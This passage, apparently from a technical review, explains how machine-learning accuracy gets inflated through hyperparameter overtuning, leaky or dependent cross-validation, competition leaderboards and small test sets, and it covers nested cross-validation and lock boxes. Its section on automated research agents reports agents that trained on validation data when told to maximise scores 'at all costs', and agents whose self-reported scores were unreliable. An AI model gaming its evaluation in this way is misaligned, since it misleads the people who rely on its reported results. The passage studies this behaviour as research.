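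In the Parkinson's survey, the correlation between sample size and accuracy was −0.38 among studies that used cross-validation but −0.01 among those that used a single split into training and test data. If varied patients caused the trend, it should appear under both methods. So should a trend caused only by noise and selective publication, because a single split leaves even fewer people for testing. The difference fits better with faulty cross-validation, in which researchers select features or tune models on all the data, as in the simulations on pure noise. Pinto Neto and Pinho treat the difference as one indicator among several, since the two groups of studies may differ in other ways.

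Winter, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *From multivariate methods to an AI ecosystem*, consider varied patients a partial explanation, which seems the most reasonable view. Repeating small studies could show how much this variety matters. If a small study scored 90% because its patients were unusually alike, a second study with equally strict selection criteria should score about 90% again, but a score due to luck should drop. This comparison is not possible in a survey that records one result per study.

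### Judging a single study

A correlation across studies does not show which small studies are wrong, but results from large datasets can help identify them. A small Alzheimer's study that reports 90% accuracy may well be right, because accuracy on that task reached 91% on 85,721 samples. A depression study of the same size that reports 90% is much harder to believe, because the best of 49 teams reached only 65% in the 2018 competition.

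Gaps in the underlying studies also limit surveys. Pinto Neto and Pinho recorded only the best model from each study, so they could not calculate how well an analyst would have done by choosing a model in advance. In 46 of their 264 studies, they could establish the number of recordings or images but not the number of people. If recordings of one person end up in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by recognising the person. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite a critique in which splitting brain scans by image slice instead of by person inflated accuracy by roughly 26 percentage points. A plot of accuracy against sample size cannot reveal that error in an individual study.

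Testing the same model on an independent dataset can reveal overfitting, but only 20 of the 264 studies did so. Ten of them reported figures that allowed a comparison between the original and the new data. Performance fell in eight and rose in two, and one brain-scan model lost 29 percentage points of accuracy.

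## Records of model tuning and of competitions

Logs of hyperparameter searches, unlike surveys of published results, can show how often the setting with the best validation score was a bad choice, if the logs contain both a validation score and a test score for each setting. Data-science competitions keep similar records.

### A search that continues too long

Cawley and Talbot demonstrated the problem on artificial data in 2010. They generated points from four overlapping clusters, two for each class, so they could calculate the lowest possible error rate (about 12.4%) and measure any classifier's true error. They drew 1,000 samples of 64 points and fitted a classifier based on ridge regression to each. The classifier's three hyperparameters were the strength of the penalty and a scale for each of the two features. A program adjusted these step by step to reduce the squared error in four-fold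 cross-validation.

On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later adjustments suited only the quirks of the 64 data points. When the researchers trained the same type of classifier on 4,096 data points and tuned it to the true error, it came within about 0.1 percentage points of the lowest possible error rate, so the type of classifier was not the problem.

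### Overtuning

To measure how common this is in practice, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed published search logs. At any point in a search, the current choice is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the true error of the current choice minus the lowest true error of any setting that has held that position. Suppose a search tries five settings:

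| Setting | Validation error | True error | Becomes the current choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32% | Yes |
| 2 | 26% | 27% | Yes |
| 3 | 28% | 24% | No |
| 4 | 24% | 25% | Yes |
| 5 | 22% | 29% | Yes |

The search ends with setting 5, although setting 4 was truly better, so overtuning is 29 − 25 = 4 points. Setting 3 does not count because its validation error was never low enough to make it the current choice.

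Relative overtuning divides this loss by the largest true improvement the search made over its starting setting. Here that improvement was 32 − 25 = 7 points, so relative overtuning is 4/7, or 0.57, meaning that 57% of the improvement was lost. If setting 5 had a true error of 34%, the value would be 9/7, or 1.3. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe, because the search then ends with a worse setting than it started with.

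Tuning can still be useful when overtuning occurs. The search in the table lowered the true error from 32% to 29%. A gap between validation and true error does not prove overtuning. If validation underestimated every setting's error by the same amount, the ranking would be correct and the search would choose the best one.

### How often it happens

The logs came from seven published collections. Schneider and colleagues had helped to produce one of them, the reshuffling collection.

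| Collection | Models tuned | Datasets or tasks | Settings per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Small neural networks | 4 | 62,208 |
| LCBench | Neural networks | 35 | 2,000 |
| PD1 | Large neural networks | 18 | At least 1,300 |
| Reshuffling | Four algorithms | 10 | 500 |
| WDTB | Eight algorithms | 45 | About 400 |
| TabRepo | Nine algorithms | 175 | Up to 200 |
| TabZilla | About 20 algorithms | 176 | About 29 |

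About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10% were severe.

These shares leave out the roughly 38.5% of searches in which no chosen setting beat the starting one by more than 0.001 on the test data, because the denominator of relative overtuning is then zero or tiny. Of all the searches, at least about 37% had no overtuning and at least about 6% had severe overtuning. The true shares could be higher because the omitted searches could belong to either group. For example, if the starting setting was truly the best, a search that moved away from it did harm.

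Some of the mild overtuning that Schneider and colleagues found is probably an artefact of noise in the test scores. They had to estimate true error on finite test sets, so the earlier setting that scored best may look better than it was.

Overtuning also varied widely between collections. FCNet had almost none, although its searches were by far the longest. In TabRepo and the reshuffling collection, more than half of the searches showed overtuning, and it was severe in more than 15%. The number of settings tried therefore matters less than how reliably the validation score ranks them.

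### What makes it more likely

The reshuffling collection, which Nagler and colleagues published in 2024, contains 14,400 random searches covering every combination of four algorithms, three scores, four validation schemes and three dataset sizes. Each search used 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases for training and validation and another 5,000 for testing. Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to these searches to estimate the effect of each condition. The table gives their coefficients as multiples. The baseline is a search with 500 cases, a single 80/20 split into training and validation data, accuracy as the score, and a penalised linear model.

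| Change from the baseline | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning, where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 cases | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five rounds of 5-fold cross-validation | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| AUC as the score | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss as the score | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
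| CatBoost | × 5.0 | × 15 |

Log loss uses the predicted probabilities, not only the final labels, and penalises confident wrong predictions. Accuracy on 100 validation cases can take only 101 values, so many settings tie and the search changes its choice less often. This may explain why accuracy has lower odds of overtuning. When the choice does change, the loss in performance tends to be larger.

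The large multiples for XGBoost and CatBoost exaggerate the practical damage. Relative overtuning is high whenever there is little to gain from tuning, and these methods often work well without much of it. In absolute terms, CatBoost's chosen setting fell short of the best one tried by only 0.7 points more than the linear model's did. The neural network had the largest shortfall, 1.2 points more than the linear model's.

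Under the baseline conditions, the final setting's validation accuracy was about 3 points too high, and its test accuracy was about 1 point below that of the best setting tried. Increasing the dataset to 5,000 cases nearly eliminated both gaps. Five rounds of cross-validation on the same 500 cases removed nearly all of the inflation in validation accuracy and about two thirds of the loss in test accuracy. These figures are averages from a model without interactions between conditions, so the effect of cross-validation on a particular algorithm could be larger or smaller.

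Longer searches raised the odds of overtuning at first, but the odds levelled off after about 375 of the 500 settings.

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) searched over algorithms and their hyperparameters together on 64 datasets. According to the summary by Schneider and colleagues, they measured the gap between validation and test scores rather than overtuning itself. Ten-fold cross-validation gave a smaller gap than a single split. Larger validation sets reduced the part of the gap that comes from picking the best score. Another part arises because some search programs use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and that part could persist even with large validation sets.

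### Remedies

Repeated cross-validation is the simplest remedy in these records, but five rounds of five folds mean training 25 models for every setting instead of one. Schneider and colleagues also examined cheaper options:

- Redrawing the split for each setting stops a search from favouring settings that suit one particular split. With a single split and AUC as the score, this multiplied the odds of overtuning by 0.77, and the final setting came 0.6 points of AUC closer to the best one tried. Averaged over all conditions, it slightly increased overtuning.
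- Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to predict which settings are promising. Compared with random search, two such programs had slightly higher odds of overtuning, but its relative size was about a quarter smaller. Only one of the two chose clearly better settings.
- Stopping the search early, once the expected gain was smaller than the noise in the cross-validation score, multiplied the odds of overtuning by 0.58. It can also stop the search before it reaches a better setting.

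Redrawing the split also widened the gap between validation and test AUC by 5.5 points in the setting where it helped most. An analyst who judged the procedure by that gap would have rejected it, even though it led to better models.

In a study of support vector machines on 118 datasets, Lévesque (2018) found that setting aside extra data only for the final choice made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search.

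### A competition with 58 test subjects

Kaggle is a website where organisations post datasets and anyone can submit predictions. Its competitions test the same problem with thousands of submissions. Kaggle releases the test cases without their labels and secretly divides them into a public and a private part. Contestants see their score on the public part after each submission and can use it to improve their models. Kaggle reveals the scores on the private part at the end and uses them to determine the winner. The public cases therefore serve as validation data and the private ones as test data.

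In a 2014 competition, contestants tried to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans. The training set had 86 people, the public test set 30 and the private test set 28. Varoquaux compared each submission's public and private scores and found that they typically differed by up to about 15 points in either direction.

Chance alone could explain this disagreement. If a fixed classifier is right 75% of the time, its accuracy on a group of 30 people and on another group of 28 will differ by up to 19 percentage points in 90% of comparisons. The competition used AUC, which varies about as much in groups this small. The disagreement shows that the public ranking was a poor guide to the private one, but not that contestants overfitted the public cases.

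### Competitions with thousands of test cases

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little sign of substantial overfitting. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, submissions had similar accuracy on the public and private cases, so improvements on the public cases nearly always carried over to the private ones.

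Roelofs and colleagues then looked at the best 10% of public scores, where overfitting should be worst. In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, public and private scores differed by at most about 1 point, and in one of them the private scores were higher. In another, on predicting insurance purchases, public scores were about 1 point too high. With 59,657 public cases, luck would account for less than half a point among the top 10%, so contestants may have adapted to the public data slightly. In most of the four competitions, Roelofs and colleagues also found more gaps than chance would produce, but such large test sets make even tiny gaps statistically significant.

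Test-set size largely explains the contrast with the schizophrenia competition. The table shows how far the best public score would exceed 75%, on average, if 1,000 contestants submitted independent classifiers that were each right 75% of the time.

| Public test cases | Standard deviation of one score, in points | Inflation of the best score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (schizophrenia) | 7.9 | 22 |
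| 3,000 (typical accuracy competition) | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 60,000 (insurance purchases) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Real submissions resemble one another, which reduces the inflation of the top score. With thousands of test cases, the differences in contestants' skill are larger than the noise, so the leader is probably among the best, but with 30 cases the leader may just be lucky.

The exceptions found by Roelofs and colleagues fit this explanation. Of the 32 accuracy competitions whose test-set sizes they list, six had 400 or fewer public cases, and three of those six were outliers. Only two of the other 26 were outliers, and in both the organisers had not split the test data at random. One of these two had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The schizophrenia competition was also an outlier, but its test set was small and not randomly split, so chance may not be the only reason its two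 scores disagreed.

*The Ladder* (2015) examines a photo-rating competition with 3,600 public and 8,400 private images. Among the 50 leading submissions, public scores tended to be slightly worse than private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally rise together over time, with exceptions such as the M5 forecasting competition. In contrast, *MLE-bench* (2024) reports that submissions to past Kaggle competitions sometimes overfit the public rankings, so its benchmark, which enters AI systems in those competitions, uses the private rankings.

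Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable, and suggest that differences between datasets may be a more pressing problem. Their evidence supports this view for test sets with thousands of independent cases. It has little bearing on studies with a few dozen people, where the best of 40 useless classifiers can look accurate.

### Automated research agents

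Automated research agents are AI systems that write training code, run it, read the score and decide what to try next. Unlike human analysts, they can make hundreds of attempts against one validation set without tiring.

Repeated tuning has caused little overfitting to large validation sets. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. The validation sets had at least 5,000 cases, or 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) for the language task. Over as many as several hundred attempts, validation scores stayed close to scores on data that the agents never saw.

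In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. They did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw the full score. On the five classification tasks, validation and unseen scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

This one-bit feedback also limits how much an agent can overfit. If it makes 50 attempts and improves seven times, the validation data affect the final model only by determining which attempts count as improvements. The first attempt always counts, so there are about 14 million possible patterns of improvement. The search can therefore overfit no more than a choice among 14 million models fixed in advance. Because the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, Bertran and colleagues could guarantee that the measured accuracy was within 4.7 points of the true accuracy with 5,000 validation cases.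 With 100 cases, the same formula gives a nearly useless bound of 33 points.

The agents did overfit when the researchers told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and gave them the validation examples. In several tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Fresh agents given only the training data and a short description of the method could not reproduce these gains.

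Noisy scores can also make longer searches useless. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 30 Kaggle competitions and ranked them against the human contestants. When the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, their average percentile was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours. When the researchers fixed the splits, hid the labels and did the scoring themselves, it was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. Choosing the final model by its test score would have added only about 4 percentile points.

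Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise in the evaluation, rather than memorisation of the data, caused the decline that earlier researchers had reported. But keeping a model because it scored well on an easy split is still over-hyping, since the choice fits noise. Their result also seems to conflict with the reshuffling collection, where redrawing splits helped, possibly because the same trusted code scored every setting there, whereas errors in the agents' own code sometimes produced perfect scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues changed the splits, the hiding of labels and the scoring at once, so their experiment can't show which change mattered most.

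Other evidence suggests that agents' own validation scores are unreliable. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that these scores agreed with test results only 72.2% of the time, and attributes the disagreement to both overfitting and differences between the datasets.

The clearest failure involved a very small validation set. In an experiment described in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from 32 of them. It could change the choice of tasks and the formula. It checked each method against results from six models, leaving out one model at a time. Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

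There are roughly 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 of 107 tasks, so some choices will match six known scores almost perfectly by chance. The experiment tested only one unseen model, so it can't measure precisely how well the methods work on new models, but it shows that the near-perfect validation score was meaningless.

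## Cross-validation and nested cross-validation

Several of the failures in the tuning records came from using the same scores to choose a model and to judge it. Cross-validation can separate these two steps without permanently setting people aside, but only if the held-out people don't influence any part of the model that makes predictions for them. Even then, a score from a small sample is imprecise.

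### The steps of k-fold cross-validation

With 100 people and ten folds (k = 10), the procedure is:

1. Deal the people at random into ten folds of ten, with about the same mix of patients and controls in each.
2. Set the first fold aside. Carry out every step that learns from data, from scaling the features to fitting the weights, on the other 90 people.
3. Apply the resulting model to the ten people in the first fold and score its predictions.
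4. Start afresh and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other nine folds.
5. Average the ten scores.
6. Train the final model on all 100 people by the same steps.

Cross-validation doesn't test the final model, so the average from step 5 serves as an estimate of its accuracy. This estimate tends to be slightly too low because each of the ten models was trained on only 90 people. The shortfall shrinks with more folds. For least squares with 20 features, 100 cases and a noise variance of 1, the final model has an average added error of 0.25. The average for the models inside cross-validation is 0.69 with two folds, 0.34 with five, 0.29 with ten and 0.26 with leave-one-out.

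Step 1 needs a change when the cases come in groups. Chemists often make many compounds by modifying one core structure, or scaffold, and a model can score well by memorising the scaffold. Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019), in *Validating the Validation*, reanalysed a benchmark of 1,310 drug-activity tests whose designers had kept similar compounds in the same fold. This prevents memorisation from inflating the score, but it can produce very uneven folds. In one test, the three folds held 36, three and six compounds. A neural network had AUCs of 0.69, 0.00 and 0.56 on them, and the plain average of 0.42 gives the three compounds as much weight as the 36. The 0.00 is almost meaningless because the three-compound fold had two active compounds and one inactive one, so its AUC could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

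Recordings made close together in time also form groups. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* (2025), a study of brain–computer interfaces, compared splits that followed the data-collection blocks with splits that did not. The choice changed accuracy by up to 12.7 percentage points for one type of classifier and up to 30.4 for another, so it also affected which classifier looked better.

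### Leakage before the split

Leakage occurs when information from the held-out cases reaches the model that predicts them. It is easy to cause by accident, because it is natural to prepare the data before cross-validating.

Steps done before splitting the data inflate the accuracy estimate most when they use the labels. For example, choosing ten of 50 pure-noise features before splitting 100 people raises the expected accuracy to about 65%. Tuning on all the data usually inflates the estimate less. Filling in a patient's missing measurement with the average for patients is a less obvious way of using the labels, because the filled-in value reveals the diagnosis, which would be unknown for a new person.

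Scaling the features before the split does less harm. Subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from all 100 people, uses the held-out people's measurements but not their labels. If the labels are coin tosses, the scaled features carry no information about them, so average accuracy stays at 50%. When there is a real pattern, scaling before the split can shift the score a little.

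Held-out cases have more influence when preparation without labels is more elaborate, for example when it compresses thousands of measurements into a few components or uses the scans themselves to divide the brain into regions. *Model-based whole-brain effective connectivity to study distributed cognition in health and disease* (2020) recommends calculating such regions on the training set only. It is safest to write all the preparation as one piece of code that receives only the training folds.

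### Nested cross-validation step by step

Ordinary cross-validation needs settings that the analyst has fixed beforehand. If the data must also determine the settings, nested cross-validation adds a second, inner round inside each training portion. With 100 people, ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidate settings, it works as follows:

1. Split the people into ten outer folds and set the first aside, which leaves 90 people.
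2. Split those 90 into five inner folds of 18. For each of the 20 settings, train on 72 people and score on the other 18, five times over. This takes 100 models.
3. Pick the setting with the best average inner score and train one model with it on all 90 people.
4. Score that model on the ten people in the outer fold.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the other nine outer folds and average the ten outer scores.

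Each outer fold requires training 101 models, so the whole procedure requires 1,010. To get a final model, the analyst repeats steps 2 and 3 on all 100 people, which brings the total to 1,111. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation of the 20 settings would require 200.

Choosing the setting with the best inner score inflates that score but not the outer score. Robinson and colleagues describe the average outer score as an almost completely unbiased estimate of performance. Consistent with this, nested cross-validation averaged about 50% accuracy in Vabalas and colleagues' experiments on noise.

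### What the average score estimates

Ten-fold cross-validation scores ten models that the analyst then discards, but the analyst usually wants to know how accurate the final model will be on new people. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) show that for linear regression, the score estimates the final model's accuracy less well than it estimates the average accuracy of the models that the same procedure would produce from many samples of the same size.

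Their proof concerns least squares with normally distributed noise. For a given set of feature values, the cross-validated error is then statistically independent of the final model's true error. This is because the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the observed and fitted outcomes), the true error depends only on the fitted weights, and the residuals and weights are independent. An analyst could therefore learn just as much about the first study's model by cross-validating on a second study with the same feature values but fresh outcomes.

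In the example with 20 features and 100 cases, the added error averages 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 between samples, so one sample might give a model with an added error of 0.16 and another a model with 0.34. Cross-validation can hardly distinguish them. The problem fades when cases far outnumber features, because all samples then give nearly equally good models. The proof does not extend to penalised models, but earlier researchers had also observed that cross-validation scores are only weakly related to the error of the particular fitted model. In a small study, the score is therefore more useful for judging a method than for judging a single fitted model.

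### Why the spread across folds understates the error

In ten-fold cross-validation on 100 people, the ten scores are not independent. Any two training sets share 80 of their 90 people, and each person who serves as a test case also helps to train the models that predict everyone in the other folds. Researchers often calculate an error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √10, but this formula assumes independence.

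Bates and colleagues set out the consequences using a result from Bengio and Grandvalet (2004). Let a₁ be the variance of one person's prediction error, a₂ the covariance between the errors of two people in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between two people in different folds. For 100 people and ten folds:

variance of the average = (a₁ + 9a₂ + 90a₃)/100

The usual error bar assumes that a₂ and a₃ are zero, but they are typically positive. Because there are so many pairs of people, even tiny values matter. For example, if a₃ is only 1% of a₁, it nearly doubles the variance.

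Bengio and Grandvalet also proved that a single run of cross-validation cannot provide an unbiased estimate of this variance for every kind of data. Zeng and colleagues explain that the scores from ten folds provide an average and a spread, but there are three unknowns: the true average, the true variance of a fold score and the correlation between folds. Correlated scores move up and down together, so they spread out less than their true variance implies. The table shows three situations that would all produce a typical observed standard deviation of 10 points across ten folds.

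| Correlation between folds | True standard deviation of a fold score | True standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.3 | 12.0 | 7.3 |

The fold scores alone cannot reveal which row applies.

Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features, of which four mattered. Cross-validation error bars that should have missed the true value 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Their remedy estimates the variation by cross-validating within many subsamples, and it gave approximately correct error bars in many examples. They also call this method "nested cross-validation", but it estimates error bars and does not tune anything.

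### How large the errors are

Varoquaux measured the error of cross-validation on artificial data. He drew cases from two overlapping clouds of points, spaced so that a linear support vector machine would be right about 75% of the time. He compared the cross-validated accuracy with the accuracy on 10,000 new cases and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size.

The table shows the range that contained 90% of the errors, in percentage points either way, and the range implied by the spread across folds. The ideal column shows the binomial range for a finished classifier tested once on that many independent cases.

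| Cases | Ideal | Leave-one-out, implied | Leave-one-out, actual | 50 random splits, implied | 50 random splits, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

With 100 cases, cross-validated accuracy has an error of about ±10 percentage points, compared with ±7 in the ideal case. If a study reports 70% accuracy on 100 people, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Error bars computed from 50 random splits are about four times too narrow, because the usual formula treats the splits as 50 separate experiments even though they reuse the same people.

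Real brain-imaging data gave similar results. In an earlier study, Varoquaux's team cross-validated on half of each dataset and compared the score with the score on the other half. The two scores differed by at least 10 points in each direction at the 5th and 95th percentiles. Part of that difference arises because the other half is also a finite sample.

In a paper on drug-activity data, Robinson and colleagues adapted Varoquaux's simulation, using artificial data with 300 training cases, three folds and a true AUC of 0.75. The cross-validated AUC was often wrong by more than 0.05. The 95% error bars contained the true value only 79.7% of the time, even though the researchers had used the t-distribution for three scores, which extends the bars 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of the usual two.

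### Leave-one-out or repeated random splits

Varoquaux recommends random splits over leave-one-out. Random splits had smaller errors at every sample size in his simulation, and with 1,000 cases they require training 50 models instead of 1,000.

Theory seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derived an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validated score. They prove that using every person as a test case equally often, as k-fold cross-validation does, is optimal when the largest terms in the formula dominate. Under further conditions, leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any k-fold scheme. With random splits, the number of times each person serves as a test case varies by chance. Over 50 splits that each hold out 20%, each person is a test case ten times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8.

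By their formula, however, that unevenness adds only about 8% to the part of the variance that comes from the test cases, which widens the error bar by about 4%. Other effects can easily outweigh this in small samples. The optimality result compares schemes that train on the same share of the data, while Varoquaux's leave-one-out trained on 99% and his random splits on 80%. It also assumes that the joint effects of several training cases are small, which is doubtful for a classifier fitted to 30 cases with at least 100 features. Under random splits, about ten models predict each person, so some of their instability averages out, whereas leave-one-out uses only one model per person. In line with this explanation, the two schemes had the same error when Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with a fixed, ideal one.

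Repeated k-fold cross-validation runs k-fold cross-validation several times, splitting the data differently each time. Five rounds of ten folds train 50 models and test each person exactly five times, each time with a different model. This also largely avoids the distortion that leave-one-out cross-validation causes when removing one person changes the balance of labels in the training data.

AUC needs separate treatment because it compares patients with controls in pairs, and a fold with one person contains no pair. O'Connell and Speiser show that the equivalent of leave-one-out is to leave out each possible patient-control pair in turn. With 17 patients and 17 controls, that requires training 289 models.

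### Permutation tests

A permutation test avoids the problem of dependent folds by measuring the scores that chance produces under the same procedure. The analyst shuffles the labels, repeats the entire cross-validation, and records the score, perhaps 1,000 times. If 30 of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (30 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.03. For the nested procedure above, 1,000 shuffles require training about a million models, which may be one reason the test is uncommon. Varoquaux estimated from a rough literature search that about 15% of studies that decode brain scans used the test.

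The test misleads in several situations:

- The analyst leaves a step out of the repetition, as in the feature-weight search by Hosseini and colleagues.
- The data contain groups, and the analyst shuffles single recordings instead of whole groups.
- A classifier exploits something other than the condition under study, such as which scanner each person used. The labels then really are predictable, and the test correctly rejects chance for the wrong reason.
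- Readers treat the p-value as evidence of high accuracy. The shuffled scores show how far a useless classifier strays from 50%, not how far the real score may be from the truth.

Another misuse is comparing two models by randomly swapping their scores within each fold. This again wrongly treats the folds as independent, and Zeng and colleagues found that it produced too many false positives.

### Comparing two models

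Recent work has focused on comparisons between models, because researchers often use cross-validation to claim that one model beats another. The high false-positive rates that Zeng and colleagues found for ordinary tests follow from the same arithmetic as the error bars. Suppose the differences between two models' fold scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten folds, the ordinary t-test uses a standard error of 3.2 points. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times reduces this to 0.6 points, although the study still has the same number of people.

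The corrected t-test assumes that the correlation between folds equals the share of data held out in each fold, here 0.1. Its standard error is 4.6 after one round and 3.4 after 30, and adding more rounds never brings it below 3.3. The assumption is only a guess. In one of the two sets of simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the corrected test exceeded its 5% limit on false positives in 44% of scenarios with ten folds and 19% with five. In the other set, it stayed within that limit.

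Zeng and colleagues propose an alternative, the SHARP test, which estimates the correlation from the data. It repeatedly splits the people into two random halves and cross-validates separately in each. Because nobody is in both halves, the two results are independent, and the differences between them can be used to estimate the variance. The test kept false positives near 5% and had at least as much power as the other valid tests. But with 100 people, it compares models trained on fewer than 50, and the better model at that size may not be the better one at 100. For small samples, they consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative.

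Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, studied how the cross-validation setup affects whether two models' accuracies differ significantly. They trained a logistic regression on brain scans and made two altered copies, adding random numbers to the weights in one and subtracting the same numbers in the other, so that neither copy had an advantage by design. When the models classified children in the ABCD study as boys or girls, going from one round of cross-validation to ten raised the share of significant differences by 49 percentage points on average. Some of those differences may be real, because a given set of numbers can happen to help one copy. But repeating the cross-validation adds no people, so it should not make a difference so much easier to detect.

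They then compared five ordinary classifiers on the same task, using four tests and 25 combinations of folds and rounds. Nearly every pair of classifiers differed significantly in some of the 100 analyses, but no pair did in all of them, so a researcher could pick a setup that gave the desired answer. Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest consistently using McNemar's test or DeLong's test (a test for differences in AUC), because their results depended less on the number of folds. But that consistency doesn't make the tests valid, and in simulations by Zeng and colleagues, DeLong's test had a false positive rate of 21% after a single round.

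Cross-validation can give misleading error bars for model comparisons, even on large datasets. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, examined the Lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets some weights to exactly zero. Cross-validation gave accurate error bars for one Lasso model, but its error bars for the difference between two Lasso models with slightly different penalties were much too narrow, even with 100,000 cases. As the sample grows, the two models become nearly identical, and the difference between them shrinks faster than each training case's influence on that difference.

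The failure occurs when at least one feature has no real effect, though ridge regression did not show this failure. As a cautious fix, Bayle and colleagues suggest calculating a 97.5% interval for each model separately, then using the smallest and largest differences those intervals allow as a 95% interval for the difference. This interval is valid if both separate intervals are, but it can be much wider than necessary. A test comparing two neighbouring penalty strengths is not very reliable.

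### The limits of nesting in a small sample

Nesting removes the bias from tuning but not the variance. The outer score still comes from 100 people, so it has an error of about ±10 points. The inner scores, which are based on 90 people, are just as uncertain. At an accuracy of 75%, their standard deviation is 4.6 points, so a setting that is truly two points worse will often be chosen.

The ten outer rounds may choose different settings, so the outer average measures the performance of the tuning procedure rather than of any one setting. Reporting the chosen settings shows readers how unstable the choice was, but agreement between rounds is only weak evidence of stability because the training sets overlap so much. A small study may do better to fix its settings in advance from earlier work. Ordinary cross-validation is then sufficient, and all the data can be used to fit and test one model.

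Nesting also fails if the analyst sees the outer score, changes something and reruns the whole procedure. If ten equally good nested analyses of the same 100 people have scores with a correlation of 0.75, the best score will be about 5 points too high on average. The outer folds have become validation data, so the result can only be tested on people who had no part in any of the ten analyses, such as those in a lock box.

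## Lock boxes, blind analysis and pre-registration

Researchers often spend months revising an analysis by hand after each look at the scores, and nested cross-validation alone does not protect against the resulting overfitting. To keep the final test unbiased, they can set aside some participants' data until the analysis is finished (a lock box), hide the true results from themselves while they work (blind analysis), or commit to an analysis before they start (pre-registration).

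### Using a lock box

Hosseini and colleagues prefer the term "lock box" to "hold-out set" because it stresses that the data must stay out of reach. The procedure is:

1. Before any other work, choose some of the people at random and put all their data in the lock box. Pilot runs count as work, because they can influence which settings the researchers try later.
2. Develop the analysis on everyone else, with as many attempts as necessary, using cross-validation to compare them.
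3. Settle every choice, including the rules for discarding bad recordings, the preparation of the data, the features, the type of classifier and its hyperparameters.
4. Train the final model on everyone outside the lock box and score it once on the people inside.
5. Publish that score alongside the scores from step 2, even if it is much lower.

The lock-box score will usually be lower than the score on the data used to develop the model, so Hosseini and colleagues ask reviewers to accept less impressive results than they are used to.

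If the lock box score is disappointing, the researchers may try a new analysis, but they must first fill the box with new data, either from newly recruited people or from a second reserve set aside at the start. Reshuffling the old data does not work. If the first lock box held 20 of 100 people, a new random box of 20 would contain about 16 people whose data the researchers had already used to tune the analysis. The other four or so would come from the old box, whose result prompted the new attempt.

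A lock box detects over-hyping but does not prevent it. A researcher who picks the best of 40 useless classifiers still has a useless classifier after testing it on the lock box.

A small lock box is also poor at detecting overfitting. Suppose tuning has produced a cross-validated accuracy of 75% for a model whose true accuracy is 65%. On a lock box of 20 people, that model will score 75% or more about a quarter of the time, which would seem to confirm the inflated figure.

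### What a lock box costs

If a model's true accuracy is a, the 95% margin of error on n lock-box cases is about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). Solving for n gives the number of cases needed for a margin w:

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a)/w²

Estimating an accuracy near 75% to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 people, and estimating it to within 10 points takes about 72. No data from these people can be used to train or tune the model under test.

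A study of 100 people therefore can't reach the 5-point margin. The table shows what it can achieve. The last column uses the formula for least squares with 20 features to compare the added error with that of a model trained on all 100 people.

| People in the lock box | People left for training | Margin of error, in points | Added error, relative to training on 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
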